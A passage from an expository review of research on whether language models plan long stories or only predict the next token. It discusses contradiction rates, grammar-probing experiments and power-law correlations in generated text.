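GPT-5 averaged one detected contradiction for every 11 or so stories. Most of the models' errors concerned facts or the order of events. They tended to appear around the middle of a story, and in passages where the model's next-token predictions were less certain.

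The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. If the models had gradually lost track of their stories, the rate of contradictions should have risen, especially since a longer story contains more facts to contradict. *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models had a lower rate at 12K than at 3K, though it still treats length as a general risk. The counts are less reliable for much longer stories. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) warns that a model judging a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words misses many of the contradictions.

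To avoid contradictions, a model mostly needs to use earlier text rather than plan ahead. If a character has blue eyes in the first chapter, the model can keep them blue in the tenth by attending to the first. Consistency across 9,000 words is therefore good evidence that a model uses distant text, but it gives little reason to think the model planned the story.

Li and colleagues found more contradictions in most models' stories when the prompt gave only a minimal set-up than when it supplied an outline, an opening, or both a beginning and an ending. An outline should help less if the model has already worked out the plot internally. But an opening also helped, even though it contains no plan for the rest of the story, so the benefit may come from having more text to work from.

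A written outline can also substitute for an internal plan. The system in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* has a model write an outline before the first chapter and then keeps that outline fixed. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner found that articles were statistically closer to human ones when the model wrote an outline first than when it continued a text. The outline would have helped less if ordinary generation already included a complete plan.

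### Models trained on known grammars

Readers can disagree about where the segments of a story begin and end. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models on artificial languages, where they know the exact tree structure of every text.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) describes experiments on networks the size of GPT-2-small, trained on strings from *context-free grammars*. In such a grammar, each symbol expands into a short sequence of symbols one level down, regardless of the symbols around it. The main grammars had seven levels, and each symbol expanded into two or three others. In the harder ones, the strings contained only the tokens 1, 2 and 3 and were often hundreds of tokens long. A short stretch could have come from several different higher-level symbols, so recovering the tree of expansions behind a string required combining evidence from the whole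 string.

The training data contained only strings, not trees, but the models learned to continue new strings without breaking the rules most of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states to identify the symbol above each token at each level of the tree. The table shows the accuracy for one of the better model designs on the hardest of the main grammars.

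| Level of the tree | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the top | 94% | 69% |
| Two below the top | 93% | 59% |
| Three below the top | 95% | 45% |
| Four below the top | 98% | 50% |
| Just above the tokens | 100% | 71% |

DeBERTa, which is trained to fill gaps in text, reached only 78% at the level just below the top. Next-token training therefore seems to have taught the models more about the largest units than gap-filling did.

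These probes needed access to hidden states from the entire string, including positions after the token in question, because the beginning of a unit often doesn't contain enough information to identify it. When Allen-Zhu and Li let the probes read only the hidden states at or next to the end of a unit, they could still identify it almost perfectly. The models' attention was also stronger from the end of one unit to the ends of neighboring units. This would let the models combine small units into larger ones, much as standard parsing algorithms do. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites further work in which transformers approximate such an algorithm.

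A model can identify a unit at its end by analyzing what it has already written, without planning what comes next. The models must also have some information about unfinished units to complete them correctly, but the probes at the ends of units don't show what form it takes. A better test would be to replace the model's representation of one unfinished unit with that of another and check whether the next tokens complete the new unit. A positive result would still need to be repeated on ordinary text, where plots don't follow such strict rules.

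### Tree-like text from a next-token sampler

A power law in a text doesn't prove that a tree produced it. Lin and Tegmark also found rough power laws in a Bach partita and in human chromosome 5, and nobody planned the chromosome from the whole to the parts. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) describes an artificial text made by matching words to random noise with a long memory. This text has the same word frequencies as a real one and matches it on a standard measure of long-range correlations, but it has no grammar or plot. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) points out that this measure can't by itself identify what caused the correlations.

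A text can have a tree structure even if its writer did not start at the top of the tree. Kühn and Rosenow used a grammar with 16 symbols and ten levels of branching, which produces texts of 1,024 tokens. Their program calculated the exact probability of each possible next token from the tokens so far, drew one, and repeated. At every temperature they tested, the mutual information between tokens fell approximately as a power law with distance. At a temperature of 1, by the chain rule of probability, these texts have the same distribution as texts that the grammar generates from the top down.

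The grammar chooses the top symbol, which is the largest feature of the text, first and the tokens last. The sampler never chooses a top symbol. In the main version of the language, every string is possible and has exactly one tree, so the top symbol may not be settled until the sampler chooses the last token.

The sampler does represent larger units in a way, because it calculates the next-token probabilities by weighing the symbols that could stand above the next token, without selecting one. A table listing the right probabilities after every possible beginning would not need to represent larger units, but it would need more than 10^1231 rows. A practical model that writes such text must use a more compact method, and tracking larger units is an obvious candidate. Long-range structure is therefore some evidence that a model represents the larger features of what it has written, but not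 that it fixed those features early or represented later words before writing them.

Transformers have enough memory to relate the end of a long text to its beginning by looking back. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much information the first half of a passage shares with the second. In books and Wikipedia articles, the amount grew as a power of the passage's length, over thousands of tokens. They also proved that a model's stored record of earlier text must grow at least as fast to capture all these dependencies. A transformer's attention cache grows faster than that, in direct proportion to the text, though the model must still have learned to use what is in the cache.

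Tree-like text therefore supports progressive determination only when combined with evidence from inside the model, such as experiments that alter its representation of the topic or the stage of the plot.

Text alone could still provide evidence against one of the views. If the dependence between words falls exponentially beyond some distance, the text probably has no hierarchy on that scale, although progressive determination predicts one. Mikhaylovskiy's texts show this exponential fall beyond about 2,000 words. Temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Kühn and Rosenow's texts kept their power law across a broad range of temperatures. But someone would have to repeat the measurement on current models writing complete stories before drawing conclusions about them.

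A power law over thousands of words rules out a writer that looks back only a few words. But a transformer can read the whole text, so it might produce this pattern by choosing only the next word, without planning ahead.

If continuations of the same opening shared minor details but differed in genre and plot, that would also be evidence against progressive determination. The plots and antagonists in *CriticaLLM* showed the opposite pattern.

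The view that models plan only a short way ahead would be hard to defend if they often included details that had no purpose until a revelation many pages later. Aurora's singing voice is too common a detail to be good evidence. A better example would be an odd remark that makes sense only once the reader learns that the speaker is a double agent. Researchers could count such details in stories by models and by people, and check that each one would be unlikely in a story without the revelation.
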